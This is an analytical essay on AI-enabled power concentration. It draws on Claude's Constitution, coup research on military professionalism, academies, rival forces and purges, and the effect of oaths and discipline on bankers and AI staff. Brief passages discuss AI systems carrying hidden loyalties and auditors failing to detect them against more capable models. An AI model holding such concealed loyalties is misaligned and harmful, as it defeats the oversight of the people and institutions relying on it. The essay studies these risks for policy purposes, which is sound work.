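If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order, developers could try to make the systems refuse instead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. According to the document, people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many hands to help them, and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as some of those hands. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks.

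Claude must refuse to help with the most flagrant attempts to seize power, and no instruction or argument can override that rule. In less clear cases, Claude has to judge whether people are gaining power by fair methods, whether elections, courts or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Hiding loyalties in AI systems counts as illegitimate.

The rule does not require Claude to actively stop coups. Claude may object and decline, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist when Anthropic legitimately retrains it or shuts it down. This is close to the refusal Atkinson wanted from officers, and it avoids some of the danger of an officer who acts on his own political judgment.

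*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, singles out this treatment of conscientious objection as the most striking part of the document. If the training works, the rule protects against some people. The model should refuse a customer who wants help with election fraud, and it should also refuse an Anthropic executive who bypasses the company's official procedures.

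The protection is much weaker against a decision Anthropic makes through those procedures. Claude could refuse to help with a coup that the company's leaders had approved, but they could then train a version without the rule. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to prevent its official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and hopes to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust.

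Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the constitution does not settle who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He also thinks it is too early to make amendment difficult, because the text is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. An article in Lawfare raises the broader question of where a company would get the power to confer constitutional authority on its own product.

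Refusal by a model also differs from refusal by a group of people. The South Korean commanders could each decide for themselves, so a plotter would have had to win over many of them. Copies of one model share the same training, so whoever changed that training could change them all at once. But if the model's rule to refuse held, a plotter would find no willing minority among the copies to recruit.

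The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic also has specialized models that do not fully fit it, and a military model could be one of them. Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect, so Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends. A slow power grab is another difficulty, because much of the work involved, such as lobbying or finding software flaws, looks legal and ordinary one request at a time. Forethought recommends that companies also log how people use their models and review the patterns across many sessions.

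A legislature could write the rule instead, by requiring AI systems in government to follow the law even when an official tells them not to. Forethought supports work on this idea, but the rule is hard to specify because people disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. Davidson suggests that a system might predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson on AXRP, worried that perfect obedience to the law could make countries too rigid, noting that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a real difficulty. He said that a government that automates its army will build in an answer to which side the army takes in such a crisis, even if nobody chooses that answer deliberately.

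Outsiders would need to check that the model follows the rule, whoever writes it. Forethought proposes giving independent auditors access to a model's internal workings, training data and training code to look for hidden loyalties. AI has an advantage here over a professional officer corps, because nobody can inspect an officer's mind or education this closely. But auditors may miss a hidden loyalty if the company's AI is much more capable than theirs, which is another reason to want several developers of similar strength.

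## What coup research shows about professionalism and loyalty

Governments have tried to control soldiers through professional autonomy and through political loyalty, and armies have seized power often enough for researchers to compare the results. Several researchers use a dataset by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who count any unconstitutional attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the head of government. From 1950 to 2004, at least one attempt took place in 381 of 7,909 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 4.8 percent.

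### Professional soldiers who intervene

Huntington predicted that professional officers would avoid politics because it would divide their profession, weaken their competence and replace its values with someone else's. Finer thought professionalism could draw officers into politics, partly because they may put the state above the government of the day. *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* (Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, 2019) lists two other reasons from his work. Officers may clash with ministers over recruitment, promotion or equipment, and they may object to being used against the government's domestic opponents. That objection can be admirable, but a general who refuses on principle to fire on protesters may also decide, on the same principle, to remove the president who gave the order.

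Alfred Stepan, a political scientist who studied Brazil's army, argued in 1973 that the effect of professionalism depends on what officers train for. Officers who prepare for foreign wars can leave politics alone, but those whose expertise covers political stability and economic development will find it harder to see where their job ends. In the 1960s, academies in Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay taught a doctrine of national security that gave the army a larger political role, and Stepan linked this teaching to Brazil's 1964 coup.

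Huntington's defenders can reply that such officers were not truly professional. That reply is circular, as Risa Brooks also points out, unless they define a professional army in advance, without mentioning obedience.

According to War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), Huntington accepted that outside solidly established democracies, officers are more tempted to intervene when they think of themselves as more professional. This concession makes his theory consistent with the Latin American cases but greatly narrows it. If professionalism restrains soldiers only where civilian institutions are already strong, those institutions may account for most of the restraint.

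### Military academies

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure something that exists before any coup. Böhmelt and colleagues chose military academies, state schools that train officers, such as West Point and Sandhurst. An academy teaches expertise and gives officers a common identity, so it is a reasonable sign of professionalism in Huntington's sense. But it is a rough measure, because an academy can be bad or openly political, and some capable armies have managed without one. Israel, for example, used to recruit most of its ground officers from soldiers who had already served in combat units.

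The data covered 5,088 country-years between 1950 and 2004, and about three quarters of them had a military academy. The study used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no event change with each factor, and controlled for income, growth, instability, regime type, the size and funding of the armed forces, and the time since the last coup attempt. Countries with an academy had a yearly risk of a coup attempt 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points higher than similar countries without one, depending on the controls. Their odds of an attempt were 1.7 to 2 times as high.

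States with strong armies are more likely to have military academies, so something else about those states might explain the link between academies and coups. The timing gives some evidence against this. An officer usually needs at least 15 years after graduation to command a battalion, so if academies matter because of what they do to cadets, the effect should take years to appear. The estimated effect does grow with the delay, and it is more than twice as large for academies that existed 19 years earlier as for those that existed three years earlier. Governments founding academies in response to immediate threats would not produce this pattern, but states building up powerful armies over decades might.

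Böhmelt and colleagues offer two explanations. Academies teach shared beliefs that may conflict with a government's policies. In Turkey, cadets learned the secular nationalism of Kemal Atatürk, and officers invoked it to justify coups in 1960, 1971 and 1980. Academies also create friendships that help plotters know whom to trust, since approaching the wrong colleague can mean prison. The core group behind Thailand's 1981 coup attempt came from a single academy class, and officers from another class led the coup of 1991. The data cannot separate the effect of the beliefs from that of the friendships.

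The researchers conclude that military academies are dangerous mainly in non-democracies, and that West Point and Sandhurst are unlikely to threaten their governments. This is plausible, but their published estimates support it less strongly than the researchers imply. The ranges in the table follow from those estimates.

| Type of regime | Country-years | Coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | How much an academy multiplies the odds (95 percent range) |
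|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 1,841 | 32 | 1.7 | 2.4 (0.7 to 7.6) |
| Autocracies | 1,558 | 99 | 6.4 | 2.2 (1.2 to 3.9) |
| Regimes in between | 940 | 93 | 9.9 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.8) |

The estimate for democracies is the highest of the three, but it rests on only 32 coup attempts. It is so imprecise that academies there might cut the odds of an attempt by a quarter or multiply them more than sevenfold. The evidence does rule out a simple version of Huntington's claim, in which professional schooling makes coups less likely everywhere.

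### American training for foreign officers

The United States trains foreign officers partly to teach them respect for civilian control, so its programs should be a favorable test for professional norms. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) examines 189 countries from 1970 to 2009, focusing on the International Military Education and Training program, whose curriculum covers civil-military relations and human rights.

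A military-backed coup attempt followed in 5.3 percent of the country-years with some training and 2.7 percent of those without. The untrained group's rate is lower partly because it includes rich countries such as Japan and Australia, which were not eligible for the program and rarely have coups. After controlling for wealth, democracy, past coups, military spending and other factors, Savage and Caverley still found that training roughly doubled the risk. Fair Observer reports their estimate for an average country as a rise from about 1 percent a year to 2 percent.

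Trained armies made 60 percent of the coup attempts and almost two thirds of the successful ones. Training therefore seems to have led to more attempts without making each one much more likely to succeed.

Savage and Caverley give reasons to doubt that the link between American military training and coups arises because the United States trains countries already heading for a coup or picks unusually ambitious officers. Washington usually cuts training after a coup, and a recent coup is the best predictor of another. American officials also set a quota for each country and mostly leave its government to choose the trainees. The link held when Savage and Caverley compared countries that were similar on measured factors but differed in training. They acknowledge that such matching cannot rule out the influence of unmeasured factors. For instance, a nervous government might ask for training when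 it sees trouble coming.

Savage and Caverley argue that a ruler who receives money or equipment can spend what he saves on protecting himself, but the skill and prestige from training stay with the officers. Two other findings support this explanation. Other American military aid had no significant effect on coups, and training had no effect on coups that did not involve the military. Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had trained in Texas, Arizona, Virginia and Georgia. He wore a US Marine Corps badge and had become popular on his base by teaching English. In Guinea in 2008, plotters who had trained in Germany spoke German to keep their plans private.

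Savage and Caverley think American courses mostly pass on a belief that officers already like, that they belong to a profession separate from their government. If so, the courses teach the autonomy in Huntington's bargain better than the neutrality. An earlier study by Ruby and Gibler concluded instead that American training makes foreign armies more stable and democratic. But it covered only senior officers at war colleges, most of them funded by their own governments, whereas many coup leaders are junior. The disagreement is not settled, but the better evidence on the officers most likely to plot suggests that training leads to more coups.

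### Rival forces

The most studied method of securing loyalty is counterbalancing, in which a ruler builds other armed forces to offset the regular army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined new data on states' security forces with sixteen case studies and found that coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers then have a reason to resist. But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely the following year.

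De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), covers 110 countries over fifty years and finds the same pattern. Presidential guards, militarized police and militias make coups less likely to succeed but cause resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new attempts.

*Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) lists several studies that find coup-proofing does reduce coups. Findings differ partly because some studies count failed attempts and others don't. How researchers measure rival forces may also matter. In a review of De Bruin's book, Jerg Gutmann wanted to see her results under older measures too, though he added that his own research had left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

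Too many rivals may be worse than none. Böhmelt and colleagues included a measure that equals 1 when a country has a single ground force and rises as other forces gain weight. In their estimates the log of the odds of a coup attempt changes with this measure, x, by

−1.349x + 0.376x².

Coup risk is lowest where x is 1.349 / (2 × 0.376), or about 1.8, which is roughly an army with one substantial rival. The odds there are about a fifth lower than with a single force, but with the equivalent of three equal forces they are about a third higher than with one. These estimates are only weakly significant, so the turning point could be elsewhere, but they fit De Bruin's account of a method that protects rulers up to a point and provokes soldiers beyond it.

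### Purges and timing

A ruler who fears a coup has the most to gain from dismissing disloyal officers, but those officers have the most to gain from striking before they lose their posts. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, lost power in 1971 after he tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin.

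Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models when a ruler can get away with it. Officers could launch a coup now and succeed with probability p₁. If they wait, their chance next period would normally be p₂, but a purge of size c cuts it to p₂ / (1 + c). They wait as long as their chance later is at least as good as their chance now, so they tolerate any purge up to

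c = p₂ / p₁ − 1.

Suppose a recent coup has left the officers divided, so that a new coup would succeed with probability 0.2 now, but this would normally recover to 0.5. The ruler can then purge up to c = 1.5 without provoking the officers, and the purge keeps their chance at 0.2 permanently. If their chance were already 0.5, the limit would be zero and any purge would provoke them.

Sudduth therefore expects rulers to purge when they are temporarily safe, especially just after taking power in a coup. Data on 438 leaders in 111 autocracies from 1969 to 2003 supported this. The finding also points to a selection effect in the case for loyalty. If rulers purge when officers are too weak to respond, the purge may have little to do with the absence of a coup afterward.

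Causation can also run in the other direction. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and found that rulers quickly take more power for themselves after a coup fails. If loyal appointments and coup attempts occur together, the appointments may therefore be a response to the danger of a coup rather than its cause.

### What loyalty costs in war

Quinlivan's cases suggested that loyal armies fight badly, and statistical work supports this. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2011 finding by Pilster and Böhmelt that dividing an army into rival forces harms its effectiveness.

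Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, asks why some states with enough people, money and technology still fail to build competent armies. She attributes the failure to how they promote officers, train units, arrange command and handle information, and argues that rulers choose these practices according to the threats they face. An officer who might lead a coup is more dangerous if he is talented, his troops train in large formations, and he can act without orders and talk freely to neighboring commanders. A ruler who mainly fears his own officers therefore has reason to suppress these conditions, even though they help an army win battles.

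Efforts to prevent coups can also cause problems inside the country. Powell argues that a ruler who relies on loyal units will be reluctant to send them away from the capital to fight rebels, especially when the threat of a coup is high. De Bruin found that rival forces also raise the risk that a coup attempt turns into a civil war, because they can fight back. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue, however, that purging powerful officers can deter unrest by showing opponents that the regime is strong enough to do it.

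### Strong armies and weak ones

A ruler who relies on loyal units gives up some fighting power, but a stronger army is not always more dangerous to its own government. Choulis and colleagues found that armies that relied more heavily on tanks and armored vehicles attempted fewer coups between 1979 and 2019, even though tanks are useful for seizing a capital. Their preferred explanation is that soldiers fear a coup in which units fire on one another, which heavy weapons would make far deadlier. They also consider whether new equipment prevents coups by keeping officers content, a strategy Huntington recommended in 1991, but they think this explanation is open to more objections.

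An army's political position may matter more to coup risk than its weapons. An LSE student project, *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, used data on 150 countries over four decades and found that military influence in government was the strongest predictor of coup risk, more than six times as important as the next factor, a recent history of coups. This doesn't show that influence causes coups, because officers who are close to taking power will already score high on influence.

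Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* reports that dictators who kept their armies either very well funded or very poor faced about a 0.5 percent yearly risk of a coup, against 2 percent for those in the middle. Well-funded armies had little reason to rebel, and poorly funded ones had little ability to. But among 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010, new democracies that inherited the best-funded armies had a 40 percent chance of falling to a coup within ten years, compared with less than 10 percent for those that inherited the weakest armies.

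Countries with marginalized armies faced other dangers, as civil wars and takeovers by elected leaders were both about three times more likely there. Tunisia's army had learned to stay out of politics and supported the country's transition to democracy, but in 2021 it helped President Kais Saied shut down parliament, a failure that a count of coups would miss.

### External threats instead of norms

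In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Michael Desch (1999) judges civilian control by who prevails when civilians and officers disagree. He argues that this depends mainly on the threats a country faces, and that most scholars misidentify the causes of obedience. The table gives his predictions for the strength of civilian control.

| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| **High internal threat** | Poor | Worst |
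| **Low internal threat** | Good | Mixed |

A foreign enemy tends to bring leaders with security experience to power, unite civilians and turn officers' attention outward. Officers also need the whole country's support to fight a major war. Civilians who need an effective army are more willing to give it autonomy. Internal conflict does the reverse, as civilian factions compete for the army's support and try to bind it to their side, and the army comes to believe its future depends on domestic politics. Huntington himself wrote that domestic war "demands subjective control".

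In Desch's account, objective control and obedience appear together because an external threat encourages both. His main evidence is that civilian control weakened in both the United States and Russia when the Cold War ended. The two countries had used nearly opposite methods, since the Soviet Communist Party ran its own organization throughout the army, so the method alone cannot explain why control weakened in both. But the Soviet state and its ruling party had also collapsed, which would have weakened civilian control whatever happened abroad.

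Desch thinks civilian control is much stronger where officers have deeply absorbed the idea of subordination, and that military doctrine matters most when threats do not clearly strengthen or weaken control. Threats also cannot easily explain why the United States has avoided coups for two and a half centuries, since it had no serious enemy nearby for some of that time. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025) credits a bargain that rests on norms, because laws can restrain armed people only as far as those people accept restraint. However, the country had only a small army for much of that period.

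The evidence is more convincing where Desch and Stepan agree. Both expect an army with a domestic mission to be harder to keep out of politics than one focused on external threats, whatever its professional code.

### Disobedience short of a coup

Rich democracies have few coups to study, so Risa Brooks looks at how Huntington's norms affect American officers' everyday conduct. She finds three paradoxes.

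Professional norms forbid political activity but can also encourage it, because officers who believe that professionals are apolitical by definition may not notice when their own acts are political. Brooks cites surveys that asked elite veterans whether an officer should leave the service in protest over an unwise order. The share who said yes rose from 28 percent in the late 1990s to 63 percent by 2013. A general who resigns to stop a policy puts pressure on elected leaders, even if he sees resigning as a matter of conscience, because his resignation can make the policy too politically damaging to continue.

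Huntington's norms also support civilians' authority while weakening their control. Officers learn to obey orders but also to see civilians' questions about operations as interference, and civilians who accept this division stop asking. Brooks argues that this happened in Donald Trump's first term, when he let commanders make more decisions themselves and the armed forces published less information. In October 2017 the American command in Afghanistan began keeping figures on the performance and casualties of Afghan forces secret. In 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district. No one disobeyed orders, but the public lost much of its ability to judge the war.

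The third paradox is that Huntington's norms make officers good at winning battles but discourage them from asking whether those battles serve the war's political purpose. Commanders can then count an operation as a success even if the war is going badly, and blame politicians for that.

Much of Brooks's evidence comes from opinion surveys, and some of it from retired officers, so it shows attitudes better than it shows what serving officers do. It also comes from one country, but it covers the kind of problem that a stable democracy is most likely to have.

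### What carries over to AI companies

These percentages can't be applied to AI companies. No company has yet tried to overthrow a state with its models, so there is no rate of insider power grabs to compare with 4.8 percent. Most of the coups happened in autocracies or poor countries, where a few hundred soldiers could expect little resistance from courts, parties or the press. The United States, Britain and other countries with frontier companies are more like the democracies in the first table, for which even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

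The explanations for these figures are more useful than the figures themselves, because some of them do not depend on poverty or dictatorship. The studies of academies and foreign training suggest that shared schooling strengthens whatever beliefs it teaches and helps graduates trust one another with secrets. A professional body for AI engineers would probably have both effects. That would help if its members learned to report a chief executive who asked for a secretly loyal model, but it would do harm if they learned that engineers understand the public interest better than voters do. A state that wanted objective control would therefore need a say in what the profession teaches about politics, as well as in its technical standards.

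De Bruin's work on rival security forces is relevant to proposals for having several competing AI developers. Rival forces stopped coups because some soldiers had a reason to resist, but these forces also provoked coups when regular soldiers resented them. A second AI company would give similar protection only if its staff were willing and able to act in time. A government that built up a favored supplier could also expect resentment from the others, although they could respond by withdrawing services or going to court, which is less dangerous than a coup.

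The comparison with mechanized armies is less reassuring. Heavy weapons seem to deter plotters partly because soldiers do not want to kill or die in a fight between units. People who used AI systems to seize power would risk fewer of their own side's lives, so this deterrent would be weaker.

Sudduth's model suggests that a government could most easily place loyal people in a company while the company was weak, for example during a financial rescue, and would have much more trouble once ministries depended on its AI models. Sudduth assumes that the weaker side can only strike or wait, but AI researchers can also resign. The loss of competence seen in politically controlled armies is therefore one of the findings more likely to apply to AI companies. Promoting people for loyalty and restricting what teams may tell each other would hurt a research laboratory even without any threat of violence.

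Desch's theory is harder to apply to AI companies. Competition with China might draw them and the government together, as the Cold War did American officers and civilians. But much of their work is domestic. Their models serve offices, schools, hospitals and welfare agencies, and could also serve the police. If Desch and Stepan are right about armies with domestic missions, a company that ran a government's surveillance or benefits systems would have more reason to care who won the next election than one that only supplied the armed forces, and unlike an army, it would be free to lobby.

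Coup counts also leave out most of what governments have to fear from an AI company, such as biased advice, withheld information or a slow growth of influence. Brooks's paradoxes are more relevant to these risks. Engineers who see themselves as neutral experts may not notice that a choice about what a model refuses is political, and a minister who defers to them on technical matters may never ask whether it is.

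The Tunisian case matters for both methods of control. An AI company that had learned only to stay out of politics and do as the government asked would not attempt a coup itself, but it might help an elected leader carry one out.

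## Whether professional norms could restrain AI company leaders

Military officers learn the norms of their profession at academies, years before they command an army. AI company leaders have had no equivalent schooling, and several hold their positions because they founded their companies. Professional norms could still restrain these leaders if they held the norms themselves, or if their researchers refused to help them violate the norms.

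### Executives and the marks of a profession

Huntington's marks of a profession are expertise, responsibility to a client and corporateness, and running a company does not clearly meet any of them. In *Management as a Profession*, Khurana, Nohria and Penrice compared managers with doctors and lawyers and concluded that management falls short on every criterion they used. Doctors must master a shared body of theory, pass an examination and get a license. Business schools settled on teaching finance, operations and marketing mainly because employers wanted graduates who could do those jobs, and nobody needs a degree to become a manager. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind trained as scientists, though no rule required it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI left university without a degree.

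An executive's client is also hard to identify. Khurana and colleagues argue that society gives professionals autonomy and a monopoly over their work in exchange for their using their knowledge for the public good and not maximizing profit. In the 1920s Wallace Donham, the dean of Harvard Business School, wanted more "socially minded business men" who would accept such a duty. American business schools later taught that managers are agents of the shareholders.

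OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to depart from conventional corporate governance. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes how OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge of its business, while Anthropic created a trust that appoints some of its directors and would eventually appoint a majority. Both companies named humanity as the beneficiary. But humanity cannot instruct, dismiss or sue an executive, whereas a military officer's client is society, which at least has a government to act for it.

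Managers also have no professional body that can expel them. In 2008 Khurana and Nohria proposed in *Harvard Business Review* that managers adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath. Richard Barker, a Cambridge professor, replied there in 2010 that management can never be a profession. CBS News' *Maybe Management isn't a Profession After All* quotes his complaint that "no mechanism can exclude someone from practice". Barker also thought that business schools cannot certify managers' expertise the way medical schools certify that of doctors, because managers are generalists.

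LeClair (2010), in *Can business schools be professional schools if management is not a profession?*, objected that Barker had overlooked what makes a school professional, which is a strong link between research and practice and a purpose beyond self-interest. But LeClair conceded that business schools will never regulate who can become a manager. That concession matters more for restraining a powerful executive than whether the schools count as professional.

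Barker's argument is about management in general, but the decisions that make an AI executive dangerous are narrower. They concern whether the tests for dangerous abilities were sound, whether a thief could copy the model, and who may change its training. An examiner could check whether a person understands these matters, as American regulators do with nuclear reactor operators.

### Researchers and the marks of a profession

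AI researchers have expertise, but it is less unified than doctors' expertise. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that developers come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. Large teams build the systems, so nobody may understand the whole or be able to trace a fault to one person's decision. Unlike doctors, who often see what a treatment does to the patient, developers may never meet the people a system harms.

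Responsibility is the larger gap. Law and professional codes require doctors to pursue a shared aim, the patient's health. Mittelstadt argues that AI development has no equivalent of the patient, because developers, customers and the people affected by AI systems often want different things. Employees of private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. He wrote before general-purpose models had mass audiences, and some researchers have since joined AI companies because they worry about safety. But he thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on developers' personal convictions, and nobody else has a right to enforce the convictions that led someone to join a company.

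Researchers have some of the fellow feeling that Huntington called corporateness. They attend the same conferences, read one another's papers and move between rival companies. But they have no power to exclude anyone from the profession. If the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) expels a member, that person can keep working, because most countries don't require a license.

| Mark | AI executives | AI researchers |
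|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Varied, with no required training | Deep, but drawn from many disciplines and without a common curriculum |
| Responsibility | To the company and its investors, with a stated duty to humanity at OpenAI and Anthropic | To the employer, with no client whose interests must come first |
| Corporateness | Trade groups such as the Frontier Model Forum | Friendships, conferences and shared publications, but no power to exclude anyone |

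These gaps might close with time. Mittelstadt notes that medical ethics developed partly in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Prussia reformed its officer corps after Napoleon defeated it. AI development has not had a comparable disaster.

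The history of medicine is also a warning. The doctors who experimented on prisoners under the Nazis belonged to one of the oldest and best organized professions in Europe, but their professional standing did not stop them. Like Hitler's generals, they served a government that had the wrong aims.

### Whether codes and oaths change conduct

Software developers already have a code of ethics, and researchers have tested whether it affects their decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer and decide what to do in 11 dilemmas. These involved matters such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. About half of the participants were told that the company's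 culture rested on the ACM code and saw a summary of it. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

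The experiment could have missed a modest effect because the groups were small and the control group had also heard about ethical standards. The decisions were hypothetical. In the most interesting result, none of the nineteen students who recognized the Volkswagen case from the news would have written the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from seeing the consequences of a decision than from reading a rule, although students who follow such news may just be more careful.

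Mittelstadt cites a broader analysis of earlier research, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes reduced unethical behavior only where organizations built them into their culture and enforced them.

Oaths have done somewhat better in experiments. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Of the 21 oaths tested, ten raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The experts who helped choose the oaths could not predict which would work best. The game was short and the sums were small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an oath would affect an executive who swore it years before a decision worth billions.

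A profession that people join voluntarily also attracts few members. In 2009 two Harvard students wrote an oath for business school graduates, and two thirds of their classmates signed it. According to ACC Docket's *An Assessment of the MBA Oath After 10 Years*, only 9,290 people had signed it a decade later, including 118 from the class of 2018, although hundreds of thousands of people earn an MBA each year.

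After the financial crisis, Dutch law required the senior executives and supervisory board members of financial institutions to take an oath, and in 2015 it extended the requirement to every bank employee. Those who take it promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the center when weighing them against the bank's. DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported on research by Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers, who interviewed 800 bankers and found that two thirds of those who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it.

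Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested the oath by sending trained actors to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each actor posed as a customer with €12,000 in savings who wanted to buy an €8,000 car and was considering a loan. Paying from savings was better for the customer, since it avoided interest and fees and still left €4,000, a little more than the emergency fund a Dutch budgeting institute recommends, but the bank would earn more from the loan.

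In the ordinary version of the visit, 46.3 percent of advisers favored the loan, although all of them were supposed to have sworn to put customers first. The share fell to 29.9 percent when the customer began by mentioning the oath and asking what it was for. A customer who complained that his own bank cared more about profit, and asked how this one protected its clients, had no such effect, so mentioning the oath did more than signal a suspicious customer. But Weitzel and Kirchler tested only a reminder of the oath. They had no group of advisers who had never sworn it, so they could not measure the effect of the oath itself. They also could not tell whether the reminder appealed to the advisers' consciences or made them think of disciplinary proceedings.

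In Feaver's terms, an effective oath adds to the internal penalty for breaking a rule. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) divides this penalty into the damage that breaking a promise does to people's self-image, their image in the eyes of the person they deceive, and their image before a wider audience. In its laboratory version of a financial market, an oath was neither necessary nor sufficient for investors to trust an adviser, and they relied on experience instead. An AI executive's public oath might therefore increase the penalty for betrayal, but a government would be unwise to monitor the company less because of it.

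### What discipline did for Dutch bankers

Dutch law also made breaches of the bankers' oath punishable, so the oath is a useful test of what an AI profession might achieve with sanctions. Since April 2015, a foundation independent of any single bank has investigated reports that employees broke the rules attached to the oath. Its disciplinary committee can reprimand offenders, fine them or ban them from the sector, and it records sanctions in a register that banks can consult when hiring.

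The foundation received 1,296 reports between 2015 and 2023, according to *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024). The committee issued 214 rulings, 76 of them about copying customers' signatures. The researchers analyzed 141 published rulings on other matters. The committee upheld the complaint at least in part in 131 of them, and in 101 it banned the employee for between two weeks and three years. These sanctions threaten a livelihood, and Mittelstadt thought such sanctions were essential and missing from computing.

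However, the committee mostly sanctioned junior, front-line staff. The most common offence in those 141 rulings, with 42 cases, was looking up customers' accounts without a business reason. The committee hardly ever dealt with a bank's policies or products, which had done far more than such snooping to destroy public trust in the crisis. A few cases involved more senior people, including three in 2022 about a pay proposal for a bank's chief executive.

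This is partly because banks made 95 percent of the reports that led to a formal complaint, although customers and other outsiders made most of the reports overall. A bank has much more reason to report a clerk who steals than to report the directors who set its strategy. Among the four largest banks, one made 215 reports and another made five. The foundation's director can open a case without a report, but did so only 35 times in nine years, almost always because of media stories.

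Herregodts and colleagues found that the rulings had barely helped develop the profession's norms, because they dealt with conduct that everyone already knew was wrong. Nearly three quarters of the bank employees who answered a survey knew of no rulings, though 65 percent thought the system helped people act with integrity. Public trust in Dutch banks rose from 26 percent in 2014 to 59 percent in 2024, but the researchers could not say how much the discipline contributed.

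An AI disciplinary body built this way would probably punish an engineer who leaked a customer's data but never examine a chief executive's decision to release an unsafe model. Mittelstadt warned that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies that employ them.

### Whom AI staff have defended

AI companies have no formal discipline of this kind, but their staff have sometimes acted together against their leaders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a $9 million Pentagon contract for software to analyze surveillance video. Google declined to renew the contract. Ignatius, in *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*, writes that senior executives had wanted more national security work and had told employees little about the project. He attributes the decision mainly to opposition from some of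 the top engineers, on whom the company's future depended.

The protesters opposed their own leaders and had no obvious financial stake in winning, so they seem to have been defending a principle, though not Huntington's. Under his principle, officers let civilians decide which wars to fight, but these engineers claimed a say in whether their work should serve a war at all. The protest fits better with Atkinson's view that professionals owe a duty to third parties whom the client might harm.

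It also raised the question of who the client is. A Pentagon official told one engineer that the Constitution and the Bill of Rights would prevent abuses. According to Ignatius, the engineer answered that this meant little to him because he was not an American citizen. The norm also had limited reach, since executives at Microsoft and Amazon faced similar protests and kept working with the military.

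Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is harder to interpret. OpenAI's board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave the staff little other explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, quickly offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to remove Altman. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days.

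Employees had money at stake because they had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many also admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse. The letter accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, and some signers surely believed that. All these motives favored signing, so the letter cannot show which was decisive. It does show that a highly united staff may not support the body that guards the organization's purpose. The board existed to put the mission ahead of the business, and the staff sided with the chief executive against it.

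The episode also weakened the idea that company structure could replace professional norms. Caputo cites the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubted that unusual structures would restrain the profit motive. After Altman's return, Microsoft gained a nonvoting seat on the board, which it later gave up. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which its nonprofit formally controls and which must consider the public as well as its shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had warned a year earlier that such a corporation can use the public interest as a pretext, because the law does little to enforce the duty to consider it.

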